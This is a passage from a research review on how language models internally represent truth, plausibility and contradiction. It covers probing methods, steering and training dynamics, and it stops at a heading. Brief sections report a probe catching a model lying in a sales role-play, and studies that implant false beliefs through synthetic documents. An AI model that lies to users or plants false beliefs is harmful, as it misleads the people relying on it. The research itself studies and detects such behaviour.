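Every language model computes word probabilities, so the simplest candidate signal that a claim is implausible or inconsistent is surprisal, which is higher for less probable words. If "red" is improbable after "The colour of a banana is", that low probability may be enough to mark the mismatch without a separate internal signal.

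In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) tested how well surprisal predicts contradictions between sentences. They put pairs of sentences, half of them contradictory, into the frame "Since …, therefore …". They averaged the surprisal of the content words in the second sentence and predicted a contradiction if the average was above a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold on one set of everyday sentence pairs and used it unchanged on all the other sets.

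| Sentence pairs | Accuracy across four models |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of everyday scenes | 61.5–64.3% |
| Where people are, such as "Mary is in the kitchen" | 54.2–72.5% |
| Facts about capitals, languages and software | 83–100% |

A classifier that used only the length of the second sentence did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. So surprisal carries some information about contradiction, but it is a strong signal only for facts. Qwen, the most accurate of the four models, also did well on the capitals when it saw only the second sentence, apparently because it already knew the answers. The high scores therefore mostly reflect conflict with learned knowledge, and the low ones reflect conflict with the context.

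Surprisal mixes a claim's plausibility with its consistency with the context. With no context, the surprisal of "Valletta" as the capital of Malta was 0.16, and that of "Brasília" was 18.1. After the false sentence "The capital of Malta is Brasília", the surprisal of "Valletta" rose only to 2.5. Adding "Since" and "therefore" raised it to 12.8, about five times as high, although the contradiction was the same.

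Models have more trouble with negation. After the statement "John is not in the kitchen", a Llama model still ranked "kitchen" third among the most likely completions of "John is in the". It also ranked "kitchen" third after "John is in the bedroom", though it identified this contradiction when the researchers asked about it directly. A word that has just appeared, or that often appears in such sentences, gets a high probability even when it contradicts the earlier statement.

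### An unlikely word can be the right one

An improbable word can also fit its context. If someone tells you that Mary is a surprising person, you may expect to hear that she dug a hole with a fork. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) compared language models with earlier experiments in which people read sentences like this. By the end of the sentence, readers tended to process "fork" more easily than "shovel".

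In nine models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, calling Mary surprising instead of boring made "fork" less surprising by about 2 standardised units, but "shovel" remained far more probable. Across the contexts tested, the difference between the two words averaged 4.6 units in the opposite direction to the human effect.

The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose the model gives "shovel" a probability of 10% and divides 60% equally among thirty odd tools, including "fork". An odd tool is then six times as likely as a shovel, but each one has a probability of only 2%, so "fork" has a surprisal of 5.6 bits and "shovel" has 3.3. Surprisal measures how probable one word is relative to all the others, not how well the resulting claim fits.

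Reasoning models did show the human pattern when Liu, Oh and Demberg asked them for judgements, but only when the context contained an explicit cue such as "surprising". So a model can judge that the fork fits even though its next-word probabilities favour the shovel. Researchers train probes to find out whether a model's activations carry information about fit separately from likelihood.

### The difference between average true and average false statements

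Much of the work on truth directions builds on Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers.

The researchers first looked for where the model represents whether a statement is true. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model a prompt about whether Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the city name changed the answer, as expected, and so did replacing those at the end of the prompt. Replacing those at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it also had an effect. At that point the model has processed the whole claim but has not begun to answer, so the researchers looked for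 a truth direction there.

Their method, mass-mean probing, takes the average activation vector of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average for the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probability that a new statement is true is then σ(θ · *x*), where *x* is the statement's activation vector minus the overall average. The only training needed is computing the two averages.

This can point in a different direction from an ordinary linear probe. Suppose that truth adds (1, 0) to a vector, falsehood adds (−1, 0), and the topic of the sentence adds a random multiple of (1, 1). If the topics are balanced, they cancel out in the averages, and θ = (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), which lies exactly along the truth direction. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, would instead settle close to (1, −1). Since (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0, this removes the influence of the topic and classifies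 the statements better. But it includes a second number that the model doesn't use for truth at all. (When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training ones, Marks and Tegmark correct for this by using the covariance of the activations, which gives the mass-mean probe the better boundary too.)

The difference matters for steering. The researchers added each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model judged the altered statements as confidently as real ones of the opposite kind. These are some of the results for the 13-billion model:

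| Training data and method | False towards true | True towards false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative and negated; logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated; mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text; mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The last row is a control for likelihood. Marks and Tegmark collected 10,000 pieces of text that make no factual claim and end in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. If truth probes only detected likely text, probes trained on this data should separate true from false statements just as well.

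Probes trained on the likelihood of text did not reliably separate true statements from false ones. They classified the affirmative Spanish statements accurately, but truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 in that dataset. For negated statements, the correlation is −0.89, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". On datasets like these, where true text tends to be improbable, the likelihood probes did worse than chance. Probes trained on true and false statements must therefore use something other than likelihood.

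The steering results are less clear. A direction that encodes only likelihood had most of the best truth direction's effect in making the model treat false statements as true, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. They tested steering on affirmative Spanish statements, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, so the experiment could hardly separate their effects. Steering negated statements would be a better test.

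Their statements are also uncontroversial, so a probe that detects what most people believe would classify them all correctly. To find out whether a probe detects truth or common belief, researchers would need to test it on false statements that most people believe.

### Why negation needs a second direction

Truth probes trained only on affirmative statements tend to fail on statements that contain "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with a model of the activation vector *a* at the final full stop:

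*a* ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·*p*·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction that depends on polarity. True affirmative statements lie further along t_P than false ones, and the order is reversed for negated statements.

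As an example with invented numbers, let μ = (0, 0), t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 3). "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'" is true and affirmative, so τ = 1 and *p* = 1:

*a* = (2, 0) + (0, 3) = (2, 3)

"The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" is true and negated, so τ = 1 and *p* = −1:

*a* = (2, 0) − (0, 3) = (2, −3)

False statements of each kind have the opposite vectors, (−2, −3) and (−2, 3).

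A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements would point along t_G + t_P = (2, 3). It would correctly classify the "uno" sentence as true, with a score of 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13, but classify the "dos" sentence as false, with a score of 2 × 2 − 3 × 3 = −5. If the training data also included an equal number of negated statements, t_P would cancel out of the averages, so the probe would point along t_G and both sentences would score above zero.

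In general, the affirmative probe's score for a true negated statement is proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

so the probe fails whenever t_P is the longer of the two. This would also account for something that Marks and Tegmark saw in the 13-billion LLaMA-2 model. In early layers, statements about cities and their negations separate in opposite directions. In later layers the two directions are at right angles, and later still they line up. The equation gives this sequence if t_P dominates early on and t_G catches up with it and then overtakes it.

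The direction t_P in effect tracks whether the two things in a sentence belong together, whatever the sentence claims about them. This is because τ·*p*, for a negated statement, is the truth value of the same sentence without the "not". It is true that "dos" doesn't mean "enemy", but τ·*p* for that statement is −1 because the version without "not" is false. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that models might represent such a "close association" between, say, Beijing and China. The concordance heads in Haiku make a similar comparison and could contribute to t_P, but neither team tested that.

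Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions by least squares to layer 12 activations of LLaMA3-8B, using statements on six topics. When they held out one topic at a time, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while t_P classified the affirmative statements correctly but misclassified nearly all the negated ones. They found the same structure in a Gemma model and in LLaMA2-13B. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated only along t_G, so the model may represent them as neither affirmative nor negated.

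A classifier based on t_G reached 93.9% accuracy on new topics, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same mixture. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from the training data, it reached 75.1%, compared with 70.2% for logistic regression. True and false statements about cities were still separable after both directions were removed from the activations, so there are also narrower signals that work for only one topic.

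The t_G classifier and logistic regression differed most when the model itself was lying. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who wants to sell a house with termites and tells the buyer that there are no bugs. Across 104 clear lies and truthful replies from such scenarios, the t_G classifier was right 95% of the time and logistic regression 79%. Conference slides for *Truth is Universal* give the t_G figure as 93.8%. The agent's lie conflicts with the prompt's description of the house, and the model could not detect it from general knowledge alone. A direction learned from facts about the world therefore also responds to some conflicts with the context.

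### Statements that are neither true nor false

A single truth direction places every statement on either the true or the false side, even when the model has no information about the claim. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) examined how 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters represent such claims. It used true, false and "neither" statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements contained invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

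They also questioned the practice of probing only the last token. "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until the next word is added, yet existing probes made confident predictions at words such as "the" and "city". Their own probe uses every token. They assume that at least one token in a true statement carries a signal of truth, and the probe learns during training which tokens do. They train separate probes for true, false and neither, then convert the scores into three probabilities.

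To make the comparison fair, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let the older two-way probes abstain when their confidence was low, and counted abstentions as "neither". The older probes still often labelled claims about the invented cities and medicines as true or false with high confidence. The three-way probe did better, both on the topic it was trained on and on the other two.

The three-way probe's directions for truth and falsehood had an average effective rank of 1.93. The rank would be 1 if falsehood were just the opposite of truth, because the two directions would lie on a single line, and 2 if they were perpendicular. The directions still point partly away from each other, but a model can apparently represent evidence against a claim as more than a lack of evidence for it.

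The researchers then steered the models just before the last word of a statement, for example after "The city of Riga is in", and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random word. In standardised units, the effect was 0.439 for the new probe's truth direction, 0.411 for t_G, the direction from Bürger and colleagues' method, and 0.155 for the simple difference of means. Although the new probe is much better at classifying statements, its truth direction affects the output only slightly more than t_G does.

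One weakness is the invented names, because a probe could learn to recognise unfamiliar strings such as "Staakess" instead of recognising that a claim has no known truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need checking against natural examples. A claim about what Julius Caesar ate on a particular Tuesday would contain only familiar words, but the model would still have no basis for judging whether it was true.

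### From improbable to inconceivable

An event can be possible without ever having happened, so a direction that separates true from false statements may not separate possible from impossible ones. To find directions for possibility, Lepori and colleagues computed what they call modal difference vectors. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) and baking one inside a sigh (inconceivable). For each pair, they subtracted one sentence's activation vector at the final full stop from the other's, then averaged the differences over many pairs. This is mass-mean probing applied to matched pairs. Four categories give six vectors, one for each pair of categories, and they chose the best layer for each vector by cross-validation.

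To classify a new pair, they checked which of its two sentences lies further along the vector. They compared this method with using the probability of each sentence, random directions, and the main directions along which the model's activations vary on ordinary text. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the difference vectors were at least as accurate as sentence probability for every pair of categories in the test data, and sometimes much more accurate. In smaller models the results were mixed, and probability was better at separating probable sentences from inconceivable ones.

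The test sentences break the rules of the world in different ways from the training sentences. The impossible events used to build the vectors violate physics, but one of the test sets includes violations of biology, such as being born with two wings. Others contain traps:

- "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" have the same words, so a method that only registers which words occur can't tell them apart.
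- Scientific research funded by a traveller is improbable, while research funded by a microscope is inconceivable. But "microscope" is closely associated with science, which misleads sentence probability.

The difference vectors handled both kinds. Sentence probability coped with the reordered words but was systematically wrong about cases like the microscope.

The distinctions also appear in a consistent order as models get larger, as training proceeds and from lower to higher layers. Models first separate inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Lepori and colleagues think inconceivable events may come first because they can be detected from how words combine. For example, "bake a cake inside" is normally followed by the name of a physical object, and a sigh isn't one. The final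 distinction is harder to learn from word patterns because people seldom write about either kind of event, so a model presumably has to learn something about why an event doesn't happen.

The vectors also predict where people disagree. The researchers measured how far each sentence lies along three of the vectors and trained a simple classifier to predict what share of participants would choose each category. They trained another on sentence probability alone. These are examples from Gemma-2-9B, for the proportion of people who thought that someone could be about to do the thing described:

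| Event | People | Difference vectors | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Sentence probability barely distinguishes these events. The difference vectors put them in the right order, though they score staying awake for five years as more plausible than it is.

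Comparing the vectors with other human ratings gives some idea of what they encode. The vector separating probable from improbable events correlates strongly with how likely people think the event is. The vector separating impossible from inconceivable events correlates with how easy the sentence is to picture. The vector separating improbable from impossible events, which marks the boundary of the possible, is harder to interpret because it correlates with several ratings at once, including likelihood and grammaticality.

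Evidence that models use these vectors is still preliminary. When Lepori and colleagues added the vector for inconceivable events to Gemma-2-2B, the model completed "Someone fixed the car with a" with "smile" or "team" instead of "hammer". As expected, the average surprisal of the steered text was lowest with the improbable vector, higher with the impossible vector and highest with the inconceivable vector. But some of the output was garbled, and the researchers compared the steered text only with unsteered text, so they did not rule out that adding a random vector of the same size could also make the text stranger. They also did not measure how their vectors relate to truth directions, so we don't yet know whether the model represents "impossible" as an extreme form of "false" or separately.

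### Contradictions and paradoxes

A contradiction such as "the object is entirely red and not red" is incoherent regardless of the facts. Lee studied such cases in Gemma 3 4B using 17 families of statements, each with a standard example, three rewordings and a coherent control. The control for the red object is that it is red on one side and not red on the other. The control for "This sentence is false" is "The previous sentence is false".

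Lee asked the model to label each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (a real puzzle that doesn't contradict itself). It labeled 47 of the 85 statements correctly. Its main mistake was overusing the "paradoxical" label, which it gave to 58 statements, including half of the direct contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls.

The coherence probes reached 0.69 at layer 12 and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. Lee also trained probes to predict the model's own verdict, whether or not it was correct, and these peaked at 0.92 at layer 17. This could mean that the model forms its verdict at about the point where it has the most information about coherence. But the model answered "coherent" only 12 times, so the 0.92 figure is based on very few examples.

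To look for more specific signals, Lee searched the autoencoder features at layer 12 for those most active on each label. One was active on three of the 32 paradoxes (9%) and on no other prompts, but those three could simply share a phrase. Lee calls these features candidates and did not steer any of them. Layer 12 is also poorly suited to this search, because 92% of the total variation in its activations lies along one main axis, and the length of the activation vector accounts for almost all of the variation along that axis.

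The evidence fits a general signal that something is wrong with a statement better than it fits separate signals for contradiction and paradox. Lee suggests that the model may have a shared signal for violated expectations, or that its later training may have taught it that "paradox" is a good response to any puzzling claim. Steering the model along the direction the probe found and checking whether the labels change selectively would help to decide between these explanations.

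### What a probe can learn by mistake

All of these directions come from probes or from differences of averages, and both methods can succeed for the wrong reasons. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run so many comparisons, without correcting for the number, that some were bound to look significant by chance.

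*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results for language models. In one demonstration, a probe used the activations of an untrained BERT model with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. This works because even random weights turn different words into different vectors, so the probe can learn to associate "terrible" with negative reviews. Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of untrained models can also produce features that seem meaningful.

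The remedy proposed there is to run the same analysis on a copy of the model with randomised weights and report how much better the real model does. For probes, this comparison removes some findings and makes others considerably smaller.

A probe trained on one dataset can also learn that dataset's peculiarities and easily miss whatever the model's representations share across tasks. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into wrong answers. The probe scored 82% on new questions from the same set but averaged 54% across eight other datasets, where asking the model directly scored 63%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%. About ten examples from each dataset were enough to get good results, so the variety of datasets mattered far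 more than the number of examples.

The studies of truth, possibility and coherence guard against these problems to different degrees:

| Study | Control for likelihood | Control for wording or topic | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Probes trained on likely and unlikely text | New topics and sentence forms | Yes, but where truth and likelihood coincide |
| Bürger and colleagues | Negated statements | New topics, "and" and "or" | Yes, by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad |
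| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Negated statements | New topics | Yes, against random words |
| Lepori and colleagues | Sentence probability | New kinds of violation, reordered words | Preliminary |
| Lee | None | New families, classifiers using length and wording | No |

Tests on very different material address much of the worry about untrained networks. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary, so memorising which words go with "true" would not have helped. Lepori and colleagues followed one model through its training and saw the distinctions emerge, which is a partial equivalent of the random-weights test.

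Lee's study is the most vulnerable to confounds. Its probe scored exactly at chance at the input, but this is weak reassurance because the probe reads the last token of the prompt, which should be the same for every statement and so can't distinguish them before the first layer. The classifiers based on wording are a better control, and they stayed near chance. Lee also shuffled the labels within each family 1,999 times and found that the real result was very unlikely to be luck, even after correcting for the 35 depths tested. Neither the wording classifiers nor the shuffling can separate coherence from whatever else the control sentences have in common.

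Even a probe that passes all these tests may depend on where in the text it is applied. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth probes transfer well between short conversations that end with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. Adding the same phrase to the end of every conversation significantly improved the results.

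## Why training produces an internal signal of truth

Nobody labels the sentences in a language model's training text as true or false. During pre-training, the first stage of training on general text, the model learns only to predict the next token. A truth direction should therefore develop only if it helps with prediction or is a by-product of something that does.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that an internal signal of truth helps a model predict text because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first claim as false can give "flat" a higher probability after "the Earth is". They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

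They looked for the pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event happened. Of the mentions with a definite label, 2.09% referred to events that did not happen. When one mention in an article did so, the probability that another did too was about 4.3%, roughly twice what chance would predict. This is weak and indirect support for the hypothesis. The labels record what the text presents as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place counts as a "false" mention.

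### What a model gains by noticing a falsehood

Ravfogel and colleagues invented a language to study the idea without the complications of real text. Each text has four tokens, two subjects each followed by an answer, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject has one correct answer. With probability ρ, both answers in a text are correct. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random from all possible answers. True and false texts have the same style and vocabulary, so a model can tell them apart only by knowing the facts.

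Suppose that there are 100 possible answers, that 80% of texts are true, and that the model has memorised every fact. It has read "France Rome Japan" and must predict the last token. If it ignores the first statement, the best it can do is give "Tokyo" a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/100 = 0.802 and each of the other answers 0.002. If it knows whether the text is true, it can give "Tokyo" a probability of 1 in true texts and spread its prediction evenly in false ones. The average surprisal of the last token is then:

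| | True texts (80%) | False texts (20%) | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first statement | 0.32 bits | 8.88 bits | 2.03 bits |
| Knows whether the text is true | 0 bits | 6.64 bits | 1.33 bits |

So this information is worth 0.70 bits per text. The model can't observe it directly but can infer it with near certainty from the first statement. If that statement is wrong, the text is certainly false. If it is correct, the text is true with a probability of 0.8/0.802, or 99.8%.

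As the number of possible answers grows, the gain approaches

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 0.72 bits when 80% of texts are true, 1 bit when half are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. The formula assumes that the two statements in a text are always both true or both false. If falsehoods in real text cluster only as loosely as they do in the news articles, the incentive is much weaker.

### How one attention head can separate true from false

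The simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has a single attention head, which attends equally to every token so far, followed by a normalisation step that divides the resulting vector by its length. Each token has its own input direction, which marks its presence, and its own output direction, which makes the model more likely to predict it. After training, the head does roughly this:

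- From "France", it adds the output direction for "Paris" and subtracts the input direction for "France".
- From "Paris", it adds the input direction for "France" and subtracts the output direction for "Paris".
- From "Rome", it adds the input direction for "Italy" and subtracts the output direction for "Rome".

In "France Paris", these contributions cancel. In "France Rome", four of them are left over, so the vector is longer.

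Before the normalisation step, a linear probe can't use this difference in length. The leftovers point in a different direction for each false pairing, so the false statements lie all around the true ones and no flat boundary can separate the two groups. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that normalisation makes such a boundary possible.

To see how, let every contribution have a strength of 1, and leave out the weights that act on word position. At the answer token, the vector also contains two parts of length 1, one for the token itself and one for its position in the text. The head averages over two tokens, so each leftover has a length of ½. The squared length of the vector is

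- 1 + 1 = 2 for a true statement
- 1 + 1 + 4 × (½)² = 3 for a false statement

Dividing by the length reduces the position component from 1 to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true statements and to 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones. These values are the same for every fact, so a probe can classify every statement using this component alone, with a threshold of about 0.64.

The normalisation also improves the prediction. At "Japan", the vector includes a component that promotes "Tokyo". In a true text the vector is shorter, so dividing by its length leaves this component larger and the model predicts "Tokyo" more confidently. After the false text "France Rome", the component is smaller and the leftover "Paris" component competes with it, so that in the idealised version the two answers tie.

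This circuit compares the memorised answer with the one in the text, as the concordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to do. But the comparison in Haiku determines where the heads attend, whereas the toy model's attention is fixed and the comparison happens in the head's output. The toy model therefore shows why such a comparison can be useful, but not how a large model carries it out.

### Facts first, truth later

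Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer models in full, including the attention and the token vectors, on 512 subjects and 512 answers, with 99% of texts true. The models learned in two phases:

1. Within the first 1,000 batches, they memorised the facts and answered correctly on more than 99% of true texts. They were just as confident of the correct answer in false texts, where it was almost always the wrong prediction.
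2. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a probe could suddenly tell true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the models began to give the correct answer a lower probability in false texts.

The order makes sense because a model can't represent "Rome" as the wrong capital of France before it has learned "Paris". The delay is also consistent with the small gain of 0.08 bits. Making true texts more common delayed the second phase further, but it still occurred even when 99.9% of texts were true.

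When every training text was true, the fully trained models never developed the signal. They probably learned to attend only to the current subject, since the earlier statement was no longer useful. The signal still appeared in the simplest model trained on only true text, where the head has to attend to everything. It can therefore arise as a by-product of memorisation, but a model that learns where to attend seems to need some false training text to develop it.

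Small transformers with MLP layers went through the same two phases on English sentences about facts such as where people work. Ravfogel and colleagues again paired true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones. Because they trained each model on only one kind of fact, the experiment doesn't explain why a truth direction learned from comparisons of numbers also works for the meanings of Spanish words.

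### Does the same thing happen in large models?

The hypothesis predicts that false statements in the context should make a model less confident of facts it knows. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B with sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable than after two true ones. Steering the model along the direction from the average false activation to the average true one tended to raise that probability, even with the false sentences still in the context. The drop in confidence alone could come from the model picking up a pattern of wrong answers in the prompt, but the steering result suggests that the truth direction contributes to it.

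The search for the two phases used saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in its training. Each prompt contained four statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its predictions. The probe's score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra entropy after false statements | Probe score |
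|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The phases overlap. The probe starts to work while the model is still learning most of the facts, perhaps because new facts keep appearing throughout training. Training most clearly resembles the toy model after step 80,000, when the extra entropy grows by about a quarter while the share of facts completed correctly rises by only five points. The researchers found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. They present their circuit as one possible mechanism among several.

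Newer models also become easier to probe as training goes on. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a truth probe trained on a million labels had an error of 0.286 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 when the model had trained for 10,000 steps. The error fell to 0.151 by the end of the first stage of pre-training and to 0.105 by the end of the second. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072 in the released base model.

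The models' behaviour is much less steady. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave versions of OLMo-3 a few obviously true or false claims with the right labels, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that labels claims by how true they sound would do badly on these. Throughout pre-training, the models switched suddenly between labelling claims by whether they are true and by whether they sound true. In another of the paper's tests, averaging several neighbouring versions of a model didn't remove this kind of instability.

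The two results are compatible if the information about truth remains in the activations while the model's use of it varies. Wen and colleagues suggest that general mechanisms compete for limited capacity with shallow ones from early training, and that recent training data may determine which dominates. They did not probe for truth, so applying their explanation to the truth direction is still a guess.

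### When falsehoods agree with each other

The false answers in the toy language are random, which makes them easy to tell from the true ones. Real misconceptions are often systematic. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was

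share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the larger model showed no preference either, scoring 48.8% overall and 49.3% on problems where both solutions had the same length. The exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution, for which the model scored 55.6%.

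The title refers to the idea that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, but two experiments Krestnikov designed to test this did not support it. The results show that prediction alone does little to make a model favor truth over a falsehood that is just as regular and common. In the toy language too, "true" means the answer that usually follows a given subject. If most texts followed "France" with "Rome", the same circuit would treat "Rome" as true.

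### Teaching a model something false

If the signal tracks what a model has learned, teaching the model a falsehood should change the signal. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false facts. For each one, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true. A separate model then generated 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. This technique is called synthetic document finetuning. For comparison, they also tried asserting the false fact in the prompt and editing the model's weights directly.

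Researchers trained a standard truth probe on 200 statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a certain airline is a company. They then applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted fact, one giving the implanted falsehood and the other the original fact. A pair counted as a success only if the probe classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. This happened for most implanted facts, both after training on the documents and after prompting, but not for the most blatant falsehoods.

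A model can pass this test without having accepted the claim. When the researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted models often went back to the truth, while those trained on documents mostly did not. The standard probe therefore responds to a claim in the prompt even when mild pushback can reverse the model's answers.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether any linear probe could still separate the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. Because they had implanted true facts in the same way as false ones, a probe could not succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

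| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Recent event covered by the training data | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
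| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The most plausible falsehoods became linearly indistinguishable from real knowledge, while those that contradict basic knowledge remained distinguishable. The model also applied these blatant falsehoods inconsistently. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

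A model can represent a claim distinguishably without representing it as false. When Slocum and colleagues broke one of the stricter probes down into autoencoder features, they found some for false claims and conspiracy theories, but also one for hypothetical scenarios and others for things that are normal or conventional. Words that express surprise are far more common in the synthetic documents than on ordinary web pages, so the probe may have detected this difference in wording rather than any doubt about the documents' content.

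In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated activations in the middle layers of versions of Qwen3-8B into the words those activations promote. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" while the models processed answers that relied on a false fact. These words were common in the original model and rare in a model trained on documents about the fact. They remained common in the trained model for other false facts it had not learned, so the training had changed how the model treated that one fact without disabling the signal.

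Another of their models trained on documents about thousands of different false facts. Each document came after a statement of its fact in a special part of the prompt. When a false fact the model had never trained on appeared there, the words for falsity were about as rare as for a true fact. So further training can also teach a model to treat certain parts of the context as established knowledge. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a model with an implanted fact may still be playing a role, and that checking whether it believes the fact is about as hard as checking any other belief.

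### Why plausible falsehoods are easier to implant

The co-occurrence hypothesis suggests that signs of unreliability in a document should stop a model from accepting its claims. Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a warning that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones, even though the models could recognise the warning when asked about it. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents appeared also made little difference. The only method that prevented belief in every category of claim was training the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the claims were true.

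Krestnikov's results with consistent errors may help explain this. The synthetic documents all support the same story, so learning it helps a model predict them, whether or not each one begins with a warning. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that making the documents more consistent with the story and more direct about it strengthened belief, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

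Prior plausibility also predicted how successfully training would implant each fact. Before training the model on the documents, the researchers measured the probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 facts, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of success. The model's own plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

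This suggests that a model is more likely to represent a claim as true if the claim fits what it has already learned. It doesn't show that plausibility and truth share a direction, because the researchers measured plausibility before the training and the representation of truth after it. The categories of claims also differ in how much training text contradicts them, which could explain much of the pattern. The training data contains many texts that contradict an inverse cube law of gravity, few about Dustin Johnson's career, and none about events after its cutoff. To separate the effects of plausibility and contrary evidence, researchers could implant false claims that sound equally plausible but contradict different amounts of training text.

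## How models register a conflict with the text in front of them

The claim "Jack went to the barber for a haircut" doesn't contradict anything a model has learned about the world. It becomes implausible only if the text has already said that Jack has been bald for ten years. To register this conflict, a model has to compare the claim with the earlier sentence, so it may need different signals from those that respond to claims that contradict world knowledge, such as "bananas are red".

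### Using one model to check another's text

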